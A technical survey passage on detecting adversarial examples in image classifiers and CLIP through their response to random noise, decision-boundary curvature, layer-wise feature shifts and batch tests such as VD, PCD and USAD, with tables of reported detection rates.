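A decision boundary can curve partly around the clean input or away from it. If it curves away, the region of the wrong class bulges towards the clean input, and an attack that takes the shortest path lands just inside the tip of the bulge. Noise in almost any direction then moves the adversarial example back into the correct class.

A small average curvature is enough, because noise moves the input in thousands of directions at once. If the boundary bends away with an average curvature k over all directions along it, noise pushes it back by about

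½ σ²(d − 1)k

from the clean input's point of view. Suppose that k is 0.02, which corresponds to a radius of 50 units, nearly the diagonal of the image cube. For CIFAR-10 and σ = 8/255, the boundary then recedes by 0.03. The flip rate of an adversarial example 0.02 past the boundary rises from 26% to about 62%, while that of a clean image 0.1 in front of it falls from 0.07% to about 0.002%. This kind of curvature makes the local signal stronger at both ends.

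Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, found an asymmetry in how the decision boundary curves near clean images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions, and the few strongly curved directions more often had negative curvature, meaning that the boundary bends away from the image. They proposed using this asymmetry to recognise adversarial examples.

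The most detailed measurements so far come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They tested two network architectures, each trained once normally and once adversarially, on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the nearest boundary, then repeatedly for the nearest one in a direction orthogonal to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by those 50. They measured curvature on 50 of the images.

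The decision boundary was more strongly curved between a clean image and its adversarial version than between two clean test images. In normally trained networks, the average curvature near clean images tended to be negative, which agrees with the earlier study and fits the success of majority voting. The boundary was also more curved in the directions that attacks use than in random ones. Architecture and accuracy on clean images made little difference, but adversarial training made the boundary much flatter.

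Paiton and colleagues also criticise earlier formulas for curvature, including one that matches the 2018 study's. That formula was wrong by several orders of magnitude on spheres, where the correct curvature is known. They accept that earlier papers may still have computed correct values for the cases they studied. Their own method also gives negative curvature, so that finding does not depend on the disputed formula.

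### How close clean images are to a boundary

A detector needs noise to change the classifier's output less for clean inputs than for adversarial ones, so the distance from clean inputs to the boundary matters as much as the distance from adversarial ones. The table below shows how many of the 100 clean images had a boundary within a given Euclidean distance. The counts follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for perturbations of each length. "Tenth direction" means the last of ten perpendicular directions, ordered by increasing distance to the boundary.

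| Distance | Normal training, nearest direction | Normal training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |

With normal training, nearly half of the clean images lay within 0.1 of a boundary, and almost all lay within 0.25. The search can miss closer boundaries, so the true distances may be smaller.

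The distance to the nearby boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions. They take this as evidence against the view that adversarial examples are rare, isolated points. The evidence is weaker for the random directions between the main ones, because the researchers left out boundary points with impossible pixel values. For the normally trained network, this removed up to 60% of the sampled directions. The boundary is probably farther away in the omitted directions.

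No noise level can separate two inputs that are the same distance from a flat boundary. At σ = 8/255, an adversarial example 0.02 past the boundary is easy to tell from a clean image 0.1 in front of it, because their flip rates are 26% and 0.07%. If the attacker pushes the adversarial example to a depth of 0.1, it flips as rarely as the clean image, and raising σ to 0.1 increases both rates to 16%. Reaching that depth from the clean image takes a perturbation of length 0.2, only slightly more than the C&W attack's average of 0.18 in He and colleagues' test.

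The clean images closest to a boundary limit detection the most, because they determine the threshold at a low false-alarm rate. If 2% of clean inputs lay within 0.02 of a flat boundary, a detector limited to 1% false alarms could not flag an adversarial example 0.02 past the boundary, because it would also flag those clean inputs.

Boundaries in many directions may narrow the gap further. Within any 50 perpendicular directions, noise with σ = 8/255 has a typical length of σ√50, or 0.22. This is comparable to the distances in the table, so clean images could flip more often than they would with a single flat boundary. The effect appears modest in Ford and colleagues' measurements, perhaps because negative curvature in the remaining directions moves the boundary farther away.

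Adversarial training moves decision boundaries away from clean images, so a detector can use stronger noise without raising more false alarms. But it also flattens the boundary, which removes some of the curvature that helps noise return shallow adversarial examples to their correct class. In He and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the majority vote still corrected 79% of C&W examples on an adversarially trained network, compared with 71% on the normal one. On both networks, it was right for 5% of examples from the noise-resistant attack.

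## Detecting one input by its response to noise

The simplest detector of this kind adds noise to an input many times and flags the input if its predicted label changes too often, so it misses adversarial examples that lie well past the decision boundary. Three detectors from 2019 also use the logits and probabilities of the noisy copies, and one adds a separate test of closeness to the boundary. Their detection rates come from old networks and are now mainly of historical interest. All three rely on attacked inputs reacting more strongly to noise than clean ones, but since 2025 researchers have found cases in vision-language models where attacked inputs react less.

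### Shifts in the logits

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measure whether noise moves an input towards one particular other class. If the network labels an input y, the log-odds of a rival class z are s_z − s_y, the rival's logit minus the winner's. Noise η shifts them by

g_z(x, η) = [s_z(x + η) − s_y(x + η)] − [s_z(x) − s_y(x)].

A positive shift means that noise has raised the rival class's score relative to the predicted class's. Because a network confuses some pairs of classes more easily than others, the detector standardises the shift for each pair. It subtracts the average shift of clean inputs and divides by the standard deviation of those shifts. It then averages the standardised shift over many noisy copies and flags the input if the result exceeds the threshold for any rival.

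Suppose an attacked picture of a cat has a logit of 5 for dog and 3 for cat, and adding noise changes the average logits to 4.4 and 3.6. The log-odds of cat against dog rise from −2 to −0.8, a shift of 1.2. If clean pictures of dogs shift towards cat by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standardised shift is (1.2 − 0.2)/0.25 = 4. This is a clear sign of an attack, even though dog is still ahead and a majority vote over noisy copies would probably return the wrong label. The rival class whose shift exceeds its threshold by the most is also a good guess at the correct label.

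Roth and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise at several sizes, with 256 copies for each combination of type and size, and took a majority vote over the verdicts. The best single combination, with fewer copies, did almost as well and was about ten times faster. They describe the test as independent of the attack, which slightly overstates its independence because they used attacked examples to choose the thresholds.

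On CIFAR-10, the test detected between 93.8% and 99.1% of PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, depending on the network, with false-alarm rates of 0.2% to 1.4%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, it detected at least 99.6% on all five networks, with false-alarm rates of up to 1.9%. It detected 91.6% of C&W attacks on CIFAR-10, but with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 10 made almost no difference. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that a later attack with a custom objective exposed flaws in the test.

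Roth and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest decision boundary on CIFAR-10 and found an average of 0.37 for attacked images and 0.27 for clean ones. This does not fit the usual explanation for the local signal, that adversarial examples lie unusually close to a boundary. If the boundary were flat, noise would typically change the labels of attacked images less often than those of clean ones.

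Their explanation is that an adversarial example sits in a narrow cone of the wrong class, surrounded by the original class. An image attacked at 8/255 is on average only 7.5% as far from its original as from the nearest other image in the dataset, so noise, unsurprisingly, mostly moves it back towards the original class. Under noise, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other rival but never became the largest. This explains why the logits can reveal an attack even when the predicted label does not change.

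Roth and colleagues also found that the detection rate fell when they weakened the attack, either by reducing its budget or by deleting random parts of the perturbation. This makes sense because the test measures how far noise undoes a perturbation, and a weaker perturbation leaves less to undo.

### Changes in the winning probability

Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, use only the probability p that the network gives to its predicted label. For each noisy copy they compute the relative drop

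r = [p(x) − p(x + η)]/p(x).

With 50 copies, this gives 50 values of r. The detector summarises them by 17 percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th in steps of five, and passes these to a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained on clean and attacked examples.

The percentiles contain information that an average would lose. Suppose p is 0.73, and noise lowers it to 0.70 in 42 copies and to 0.10 in the other eight, which have crossed a boundary. As a fraction of p, the average drop is 0.17, the same as if every copy had lost 17% of its confidence. But the median drop is only 0.04 while the 90th percentile is 0.86, which shows that a boundary is near.

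On CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUC of 0.928 against BIM and 0.957 against C&W. Feature Squeezing, an older detector that compares the prediction for an image with the prediction for a smoothed or coarser version of it, had AUCs of 0.897 and 0.916. The gap was much wider for BIM on ImageNet, where this detector had an AUC of 0.919 and Feature Squeezing had 0.461. On MNIST, the two performed about equally well.

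Huang and colleagues improved the results further by retraining the classifier on noisy images, so that its output on clean images would be less sensitive to noise. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate for C&W attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.1% to 98.7%, while the classifier lost one to three percentage points of accuracy. The method can run on any classifier, but its best results require this retraining.

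They also give a rule for choosing the noise level, which assumes that the decision boundary is flat. If the boundary is no more than 2.05σ away, there is at least a 63% chance that one or more of 50 noisy copies will cross it. With their σ of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, that distance is about 0.10. Detection was reliable for perturbations up to a length of 0.1, and beyond that it fell roughly in proportion to the length.

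The BIM attack that Huang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 moved images only a short distance. It could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The perturbation therefore had a Euclidean length of at most 0.055, compared with 0.87 for a budget of 4/255. The detector also did well against C&W, even though those perturbations had a length of 0.29, presumably because C&W stops just past the decision boundary. When Huang and colleagues tuned C&W to raise the average winning probability from 0.73 to 0.97, a detector trained on BIM examples caught 83.7% of the attacks instead of 95%.

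Longer perturbations therefore made detection harder for them and easier for Roth and colleagues. The softmax function probably explains much of this difference, because it turns the same change in the logits into a much smaller change in probability when one class is far ahead. A test on probabilities therefore loses the signal as the attack pushes the input further into the wrong class, though a test on logits may keep it.

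### Two tests that pull an attacker in opposite directions

An attacker can pass a stability test by pushing the input deeper into the wrong class. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) adds a closeness test meant to catch such inputs.

The stability test adds Gaussian noise to the input and sums the absolute changes in the probabilities of all classes. A large total suggests that the input is adversarial. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

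In the closeness test, the detector attacks the input with PGD and counts the steps until the label changes. It does this once towards a randomly chosen class and once towards any class other than the predicted one. A high count is suspicious because clean images normally have a boundary nearby in the direction of an attack. The detector flags the input if the total change or either count is too high.

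Clean images pass both tests because small changes in a few specific directions can change the predicted class, but random noise usually doesn't. An ordinary attack leaves the image too close to the decision boundary, so it fails the stability test. If the attacker moves the image farther past the boundary to make it stable, it fails the closeness test.

Yu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, trying both to fool the classifier and to minimise its reaction to noise. After about 100 steps, the reaction to noise had fallen into the range of clean images. At almost the same point, the number of PGD steps needed to reach a random class began to exceed the range for clean images. By step 400, the 30th-to-70th percentile ranges of the two distributions hardly overlapped.

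This is good evidence that the tests conflict in practice, but they would not have to conflict if the boundary were flat. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 has about 150,000 pixel values. The detector's own PGD can change each value by up to 0.03, so it can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 11.6. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves an image by only about 0.1 in any given direction. A flat boundary 1 unit from the image is therefore ten standard deviations of the noise away, but well within PGD's range. Both a clean image and an adversarial example at that distance would pass both tests.

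The conflict must have another cause. The boundary near adversarial examples may be strongly curved, so they would have to lie farther from it than clean images do to be stable. The closeness test also uses a random target class, so the attacker has to stay near the boundaries of many classes, not just the original one. Yu and colleagues only postulate that the combination is hard to imitate, and attackers who optimise against both tests sometimes evade them.

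They also warn that both assumptions fail on CIFAR-10. Their network there tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet network, and clean images in a lower-dimensional space tend to lie farther from a boundary. They recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold. The detector is also slow. It takes about five seconds to check a clean image, and the closeness test takes up nearly all of that time.

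The next table collects detection rates for attackers who ignore the detector, with all budgets on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Detector | Data | Attack | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues, 7-layer network | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| Roth and colleagues, ResNet-101 | ImageNet | PGD, 2/255 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, noise-trained ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | BIM, 0.26/255 | 5% | 91.2% |
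| Huang and colleagues, noise-trained ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | C&W, smallest change | 5% | 98.7% |
| Yu and colleagues, ResNet-101 | ImageNet | PGD, 7.7/255 | 5% | 97.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, ResNet-101 | ImageNet | C&W loss, 7.7/255 | 5% | 98.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, ResNet-101 | ImageNet | PGD, 25.5/255 | 5% | 89.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, ResNet-101 | ImageNet | C&W loss, 25.5/255 | 5% | 57.0% |

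The budgets and false-alarm rates differ too much to rank all the rows. The last four can be compared with each other, and they show that a larger budget can make an attack much harder to detect even when the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector. At 25.5/255, however, the changes are often visible to a person.

### Images that noise moves too little

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found the opposite of what the older detectors assume. They measured how far noise moves an image's embedding in CLIP, relative to the length of the embedding:

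τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖/‖f(x)‖,

where each entry of n is uniform between −a and a. For small noise, with a equal to 1/255 or 4/255, images attacked with PGD drifted less than clean ones. Only under larger noise did they become vulnerable, and their drift then grew disproportionately. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". They took 100 random images from each of 16 datasets and attacked them with a budget of 1/255.

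They use the drift to decide when to repair an image. If τ at 4/255 is below 0.2, they search for a change of up to 4/255 per pixel value that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position, hoping to move it out of the wrong class. This raised CLIP's average accuracy on attacked images from 2.7% to 39.2% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 61.5% to 59.8%.

Those accuracies do not measure how many attacked images fell below the threshold. In another of their experiments, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 28.8% to 52.4%. The threshold only determines which images the method tries to repair, so many attacked CIFAR-10 images must drift by more than 0.2. The higher threshold also made the method alter many more clean images, and average clean accuracy fell to 47.8%.

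Xing and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. For small noise n, the drift is about ‖Jn‖, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. They argue that PGD follows directions in which the embedding responds strongly, and that random noise has almost no component along those directions, so it hardly moves an attacked image's embedding.

This argument is incomplete, because random noise also has almost no component along any particular direction at a clean image. For uniform noise, the average squared drift is a²/3 times the sum of the squared entries of J. An attacked image is more stable only if this sum is smaller there than at the clean image, which following the gradient does not guarantee. The measurements are much better evidence for false stability than the derivation.

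Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, object that the drift under small noise separates clean and attacked images poorly, particularly in datasets with fine distinctions between classes. They subtract the drift under noise of 4/255 from the drift under noise of 32/255, and treat the image as attacked if the difference exceeds 0.32. Suppose a clean image drifts by 0.15 under the small noise and 0.40 under the large, while an attacked one drifts by 0.08 and 0.55. The differences are 0.25 and 0.47, so only the second exceeds the threshold. The attacked image scores higher both because it drifts less under the small noise and because it drifts more under the large.

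Deng and colleagues also report accuracy after a repair, which here includes flipping and cropping the image. Against AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255, their method raised average accuracy from 0.07% to 56.9%. When they used the threshold rule of Xing and colleagues instead and kept the rest of the method, average accuracy was only 10.4%. The same substitution lowered accuracy much less against PGD, from 55.1% to 46.7%.

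False stability may therefore depend on the attack. Deng and colleagues also report that strong attacks tend to shorten the embedding, and τ divides the embedding's movement by its length. If noise moves an embedding of length 10 by 1.5, the drift is 0.15. If an attack shortens the embedding to 7 and noise still moves it by 1.5, the drift is 0.21, so a threshold of 0.2 no longer marks it as falsely stable.

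### Attack strength, noise size and the quantity measured

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used very different amounts of noise. Uniform noise between −a and a has a standard deviation of a/√3, so all the noise levels can be compared by standard deviation.

| Study | Standard deviation of the noise | Quantity measured | Reaction of attacked images compared with clean ones |
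|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, a = 1/255 | 0.6/255 | embedding | weaker |
| Xing and colleagues, a = 4/255 | 2.3/255 | embedding | weaker |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 12.8/255 | winning probability | stronger |
| Deng and colleagues, a = 32/255 | 18.5/255 | embedding, minus the drift at a = 4/255 | stronger |
| Yu and colleagues, ImageNet | 25.5/255 | all probabilities | stronger |

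On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues used noise 11 times as large as the noise at which Xing and colleagues found false stability. CLIP's attacked images also become vulnerable under larger noise, so the two results are compatible.

However, noise size cannot be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of only 2.6/255. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, their stability test still caught more than 95% of PGD images in two of three settings, even though the attack was designed to pass it.

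The strength of the attack also matters, especially for detectors that use labels. CLIP takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so even a budget of 1/255 allows a perturbation of length 1.52. If only half of that length lies beyond a flat boundary, the image is still 84 standard deviations from the boundary for noise with a = 4/255, and its label should almost never change.

The accuracy figures are consistent with this. When Xing and colleagues added noise of that size to PGD images, CLIP's average accuracy rose only from 2.7% to 3.9%. For an attack that used the C&W loss with a fixed budget, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.8%. The majority vote in He and colleagues' test did much better on C&W examples, but those came from the version of the attack that minimizes the change to the image.

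Whether an attacked image appears more or less stable under noise than a clean one can depend on the quantity measured. Embedding drift measures total distance regardless of direction, whereas the log-odds depend only on movement in one direction. Suppose noise moves a clean image's features by 3 units in no particular direction, and an attacked image's features by 2 units, of which 1.5 are towards the original class. The attacked image is then more stable than the clean one when measured by drift, but less stable when measured by log-odds.

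The response to noise also depends on the model. Xing and colleagues contrast their finding with Hedge Defense, an earlier method for adversarially trained classifiers, whose developers found that attacked images were more vulnerable to small noise than clean ones. Xing and colleagues also found that fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images reduces its drift on clean images by orders of magnitude. A threshold of 0.2 would then be useless, so they compute the drift with the original encoder.

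This reconciliation is plausible but untested. None of these studies measured label changes, logit shifts and embedding drift on the same attacked images across a range of noise sizes, though such an experiment would be fairly easy to run.

Until someone does this, it is risky for a detector to flag only strong reactions or only weak ones. A two-sided threshold covers both cases but needs a slightly higher cutoff to keep the same false alarm rate. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, a one-sided test with 1% false alarms flags scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and a two-sided test flags scores more than 2.58 away in either direction.

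### Following a change through the layers

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) looked for the place inside the network where a small change becomes a large one. They compared clean images with altered versions and measured how much the difference between the two grew from each layer to the next. The growth exceeded a reference level at one or more layers in 3.6% of cases for harmless alterations, averaged over 12 combinations of dataset and model, and in 87.5% of cases for attacks. For attacks, a single step between layers accounted on average for 70% of the total growth.

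A detector never sees the clean original, so these are not detection rates. Yun and colleagues therefore use two scores that need only the input. For the recovery score, they train small networks on clean data to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. If an attack changes the features abruptly at one layer, the last layer may no longer match the earlier ones, and the reconstruction fails. The score combines the average reconstruction error with how concentrated the errors are in a few layers.

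The logit score is closer to the noise tests, but it replaces random noise with up to six learned transformations of the image. Training on clean data makes these transformations change the features while leaving the prediction stable. The score averages

log(H · Δp) − log(Δz)

over the transformations, apart from a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite. H is the entropy of the original prediction, Δp is the squared distance between the predicted label, written as a probability of 1, and the probabilities after the transformation, and Δz is the average squared change in the features.

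A falsely stable input could raise or lower this score. Its features move little, so Δz is small, which raises the score. But if the attack has made the network very confident, H and Δp are also small, which lowers it.

The combined detector can handle both cases because it is two-sided, counting unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. It converts each score into a standard normal value by its rank among clean inputs, then adds the squares of the two values. An input with a recovery value of 0.5 and a logit value of −3 gets a combined score of 0.25 + 9 = 9.25, the same as if its logit value were +3. If the two scores were independent, 1% of clean inputs would have a combined score above 9.21, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would narrowly flag this input. The scores may not be independent, so Yun and colleagues set the threshold from a separate set of clean inputs. For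 a 1% false-alarm target and 999 such inputs, the threshold is the 990th-lowest combined score.

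## A batch test that combines noise response with feature spread

The variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely two batches spread in feature space, but it doesn't measure how the network responds to small changes to each input. Zhou and colleagues add a second statistic to measure this, the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD). They combine the two in a batch test called Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection (USAD).

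### From noisy copies to a distance between batches

PCD starts by making 200 noisy copies of each input. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1/255, one step on the usual pixel scale. The network computes the features of every copy, and the detector summarises their scatter in a covariance matrix:

Σₓ = (1/199) Σₖ (f(x + δₖ) − f̄ₓ)(f(x + δₖ) − f̄ₓ)ᵀ,

where δₖ is the noise in copy k and f̄ₓ is the average feature vector of the 200 copies. The diagonal of the matrix contains the variance of each feature. The other entries show how pairs of features vary together.

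Suppose a network has two features, and four noisy copies of an input give (1.2, 2.1), (0.8, 1.9), (1.1, 2.0) and (0.9, 2.0). The average is (1.0, 2.0). Dividing by 3, one less than the number of copies, gives variances of 0.033 and 0.007 and a covariance of 0.013. The first feature reacts more strongly to noise than the second, and the two tend to rise and fall together.

Each input is now a matrix, so the test needs a kernel that measures how similar two matrices are. Zhou and colleagues use one of two:

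exp(−‖Σₓ − Σᵧ‖²/b²) or exp(−‖log Σₓ − log Σᵧ‖²/b²),

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries and b is the bandwidth. The first kernel compares absolute sizes, and the second compares ratios. If a variance rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the absolute difference is 0.03, and if it rises from 1 to 4, the difference is 3. The logarithm rises by 1.39 in both cases.

Before this step, principal component analysis reduces the number of features. Some reduction is necessary for large networks because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but 200 copies can vary in at most 199 directions, so most of the variances would be zero.

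PCD is the MMD between the clean matrices and the query matrices. Because MMD responds to differences in either direction, PCD can detect attacked inputs whether they react more or less to noise than clean ones. This is useful at a noise level of 1/255, since Xing and colleagues found false stability in CLIP at slightly lower and slightly higher levels. Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial features to be less stable than clean ones. PCD's high power doesn't confirm this, because the test would also reject if adversarial features were more stable.

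### What the covariance measures

Zhou and colleagues do not derive what Σₓ depends on, but a first-order approximation makes it fairly clear. For small noise,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ,

where J is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the pixels. Subtracting the average removes f(x). The noise has covariance σ²I, so

Σₓ ≈ J(σ²I)Jᵀ = σ²JJᵀ.

PCD therefore compares how steeply and in which directions the features change around each input. The approximation is rough because noise with σ = 1/255 has a typical length of 0.22 on a CIFAR-10 image, and the slope of the features can change over that distance.

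This formula omits the weights and constants of the final layer, although they determine where the decision boundary lies. The picture with a logit of 3 for cat and 1 for dog has features 4 units from the boundary. Adding 1 to the constant for dog halves this distance to 2 units, but the features and their derivatives stay the same, so Σₓ does too. If the features were a linear function of the pixels, the Jacobian would be the same everywhere and PCD would be zero, however close the queries were to the boundary.

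The same approximation shows how PCD relates to the flip rate. Let w be the difference between the weight vectors of the two top classes and s the gap between their logits. Noise changes this gap by an amount with variance wᵀΣₓw, so

P(flip) ≈ Φ(−s/√(wᵀΣₓw)).

PCD uses Σₓ but neither s nor w. It measures local uncertainty by how strongly the features respond to noise, which does not determine the size of the gap. Any link between this response and distance to the boundary depends on how the network behaves.

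Label changes can hardly explain PCD's results. With noise of σ = 1/255, an input 0.02 from a flat decision boundary is about five standard deviations away, so the chance that any of 200 noisy copies changes label is roughly 3 in 100,000.

PCD also leaves out the effect that Roth and colleagues use, that noise tends to move an attacked input back towards its original class. The covariance Σₓ measures scatter around the average features of the noisy copies, not around the features of the input without noise. If a feature is 5.0 without noise and about 4.4 in every noisy copy, the shift of 0.6 could be good evidence of an attack, but Σₓ measures only the small scatter around 4.4. A statistic that also compared these shifts might find attacks that PCD misses.

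### How USAD weights the two statistics

VD and PCD have different scales, so their raw values cannot simply be added. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly draw two separate batches of clean images and compute both statistics for each pair of batches. This gives a 2 × 2 covariance matrix Σ_A, which records how much VD and PCD fluctuate on clean data and whether they fluctuate together. The combined statistic, whose weighting comes from MMD-DUAL, is

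T = (VD, PCD) Σ_A⁻¹ (VD, PCD)ᵀ.

It has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance. If v and p are VD and PCD divided by their standard deviations on clean data, and r is their correlation there, it becomes

T = (v² + p² − 2rvp)/(1 − r²).

With no correlation, T is 9 when v = 3 and p = 0, and 18 when v = 3 and p = 3, so the second signal doubles the score. With r = 0.5, T is 12 in both cases. A joint rise is then partly redundant, because the two statistics also tend to rise together on clean data.

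With this weighting, an attack that shifts one statistic can be harder to detect if it also moderately shifts the other. For example, with r = 0.5 and v fixed at 3, raising p from 0 to 1.5 lowers T from 12 to 9. The size of this effect in practice depends on the correlation r, and the effect disappears if r is zero.

Σ_A comes from clean data and stays fixed during the test, although Zhou and colleagues call the combination adaptive. The attack changes VD and PCD but not the weights. Fixing the weights is sensible because estimating them from the query batch would require a way to tell which queries were adversarial. However, USAD can't adjust the weights when one signal becomes useless in a batch.

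The permutation test recomputes both statistics for each shuffle and combines them with the same Σ_A. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual limit on false alarms holds for VD, PCD and USAD, although for USAD Σ_A must come from clean images that are not in the test.

The other theorems show that, as both batches grow in proportion, the power of VD approaches 1 if the two distributions differ in spread, and the power of PCD approaches 1 if the average vectors of their covariance matrices differ in the kernel's space. The power of USAD approaches 1 if either difference is present, provided that the ratio of the larger eigenvalue of Σ_A to the smaller one stays bounded. This condition is plausible because on clean data both statistics shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the batch size. It would fail if the two statistics became almost perfectly correlated.

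These results hold because shuffling mixes clean and adversarial inputs, so the shuffled statistics approach zero as the batches grow, while the unshuffled statistic approaches a positive value. But the theorems do not establish how many queries are enough, or that USAD has more power than VD or PCD alone at any particular batch size.

Zhou and colleagues also show how to divide both statistics into contributions from individual queries, which could help an operator decide which inputs in a flagged batch to inspect first. If the batch is too spread out, for instance, the queries least similar to the rest contribute most to VD. The false-alarm guarantee, however, applies only to the batch as a whole.

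### Evidence that the two signals differ

In the toy experiment with a straight decision boundary, each statistic changed without the other changing. PCD rose as the queries came closer to the boundary, from 0.0001 at a distance of 0.2 to 0.12 at 0.1, 1.07 at 0.05 and 1.64 at 0.02. The largest possible PCD with these kernels is 2, so the closest queries reacted to noise as almost no clean input did.

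The toy classifier's features must change more steeply near its boundary, because under the Jacobian formula PCD would otherwise have stayed at zero. The link between boundary distance and noise response is therefore built into the toy classifier, so the experiment cannot show that real networks have it.

Zhou and colleagues also measured both factors for real attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1/255 and batches of 50.

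| Attack | Change in spread | Power of VD | Power of PCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.0464 | 0.261 | 0.222 |
| C&W | 0.0699 | 0.507 | 0.234 |
| PGD | 0.0800 | 0.653 | 0.251 |
| FGSM | 0.1402 | 0.794 | 0.311 |

VD had more power against attacks that changed the spread more, as expected, since VD is computed from the change in spread. PCD had its highest power against FGSM examples, which were the closest to the decision boundary in feature space. It had its lowest power against AutoAttack examples, which lay 2.112 units from the boundary on average.

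These four attacks do not separate the two causes. FGSM has both the largest change in spread and the smallest boundary distance, and the power of VD and PCD increases in the same order across all four attacks. One underlying difference between the attacks could produce both trends. Separating the causes would require some attacks that change the spread a lot but stop far from the boundary, and others that do the reverse.

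One possible explanation is that the batches contain only attacks that fooled the classifier. With a budget of 1/255, the single step of FGSM probably succeeds mainly on images that were already close to a decision boundary, while AutoAttack also succeeds on images farther away. The images on which FGSM succeeds may therefore have had unusual features before the attack. A simple control would be to run VD and PCD on the clean originals of the successful attacks. If the tests often flagged those too, part of their power would come from how the images were selected.

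### Results by attack and by network

The results at larger budgets are better evidence that the two signals differ, because neither statistic is stronger in every case. The next table shows power at a budget of 2/255 with 50 queries, for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: PCD | CIFAR-10: VD | CIFAR-10: USAD | ImageNet: PCD | ImageNet: VD | ImageNet: USAD |
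|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.752 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| BIM | 0.274 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.505 | 0.467 | 0.634 |
| C&W | 0.192 | 0.756 | 0.850 | 0.822 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| FGSM | 0.303 | 0.835 | 0.842 | 0.210 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| PGD | 0.257 | 0.687 | 0.925 | 0.755 | 0.335 | 0.813 |

On CIFAR-10, VD had more power than PCD against every attack. On ImageNet, PCD had more power than VD against BIM, FGSM and PGD, and the margin was wide for PGD. USAD had at least as much power as the better of the two in every row.

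How easily an attack can be detected depends on the network and the images as well as the attack. At a budget of 1/255, FGSM was the easiest of the attacks for VD to detect on CIFAR-10, where VD's power was 0.794. On ImageNet at the same budget, VD's power was 0.043, which amounts to no detection, and USAD's was only 0.135.

The next table compares five networks at a budget of 4/255. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The ResNet-18 and the two WideResNets classify CIFAR-10.

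| Network | PGD: PCD | PGD: VD | PGD: USAD | FGSM: PCD | FGSM: VD | FGSM: USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.945 | 0.987 |
| WideResNet-28 | 0.937 | 0.321 | 0.959 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| WideResNet-70 | 0.953 | 0.844 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.516 | 0.966 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.766 | 1.000 |

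VD's power against PGD on WideResNet-28 was only 0.321, compared with 0.367 for SAMMD and 0.882 for MMD-DUAL, so VD's advantage over MMD on the ResNet-18 does not carry over to every network. Against C&W on WideResNet-28, VD's power was 0.484, compared with 0.910 for PCD and 0.938 for MMD-DUAL. USAD had the highest power against both attacks, 0.959 for PGD and 0.953 for C&W, but its lead over MMD-DUAL against C&W was small.

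The transformer under FGSM is the clearest reversal. PCD had a power of 1.000 at every budget from 1/255 to 8/255. VD stayed between 0.53 and 0.81, and its power fell after 3/255 even though the attack grew stronger. SAMMD had a power of 1.000 from 2/255 onwards, so the features had clearly changed. Their total spread must have changed much less, which would explain why VD often missed the attack.

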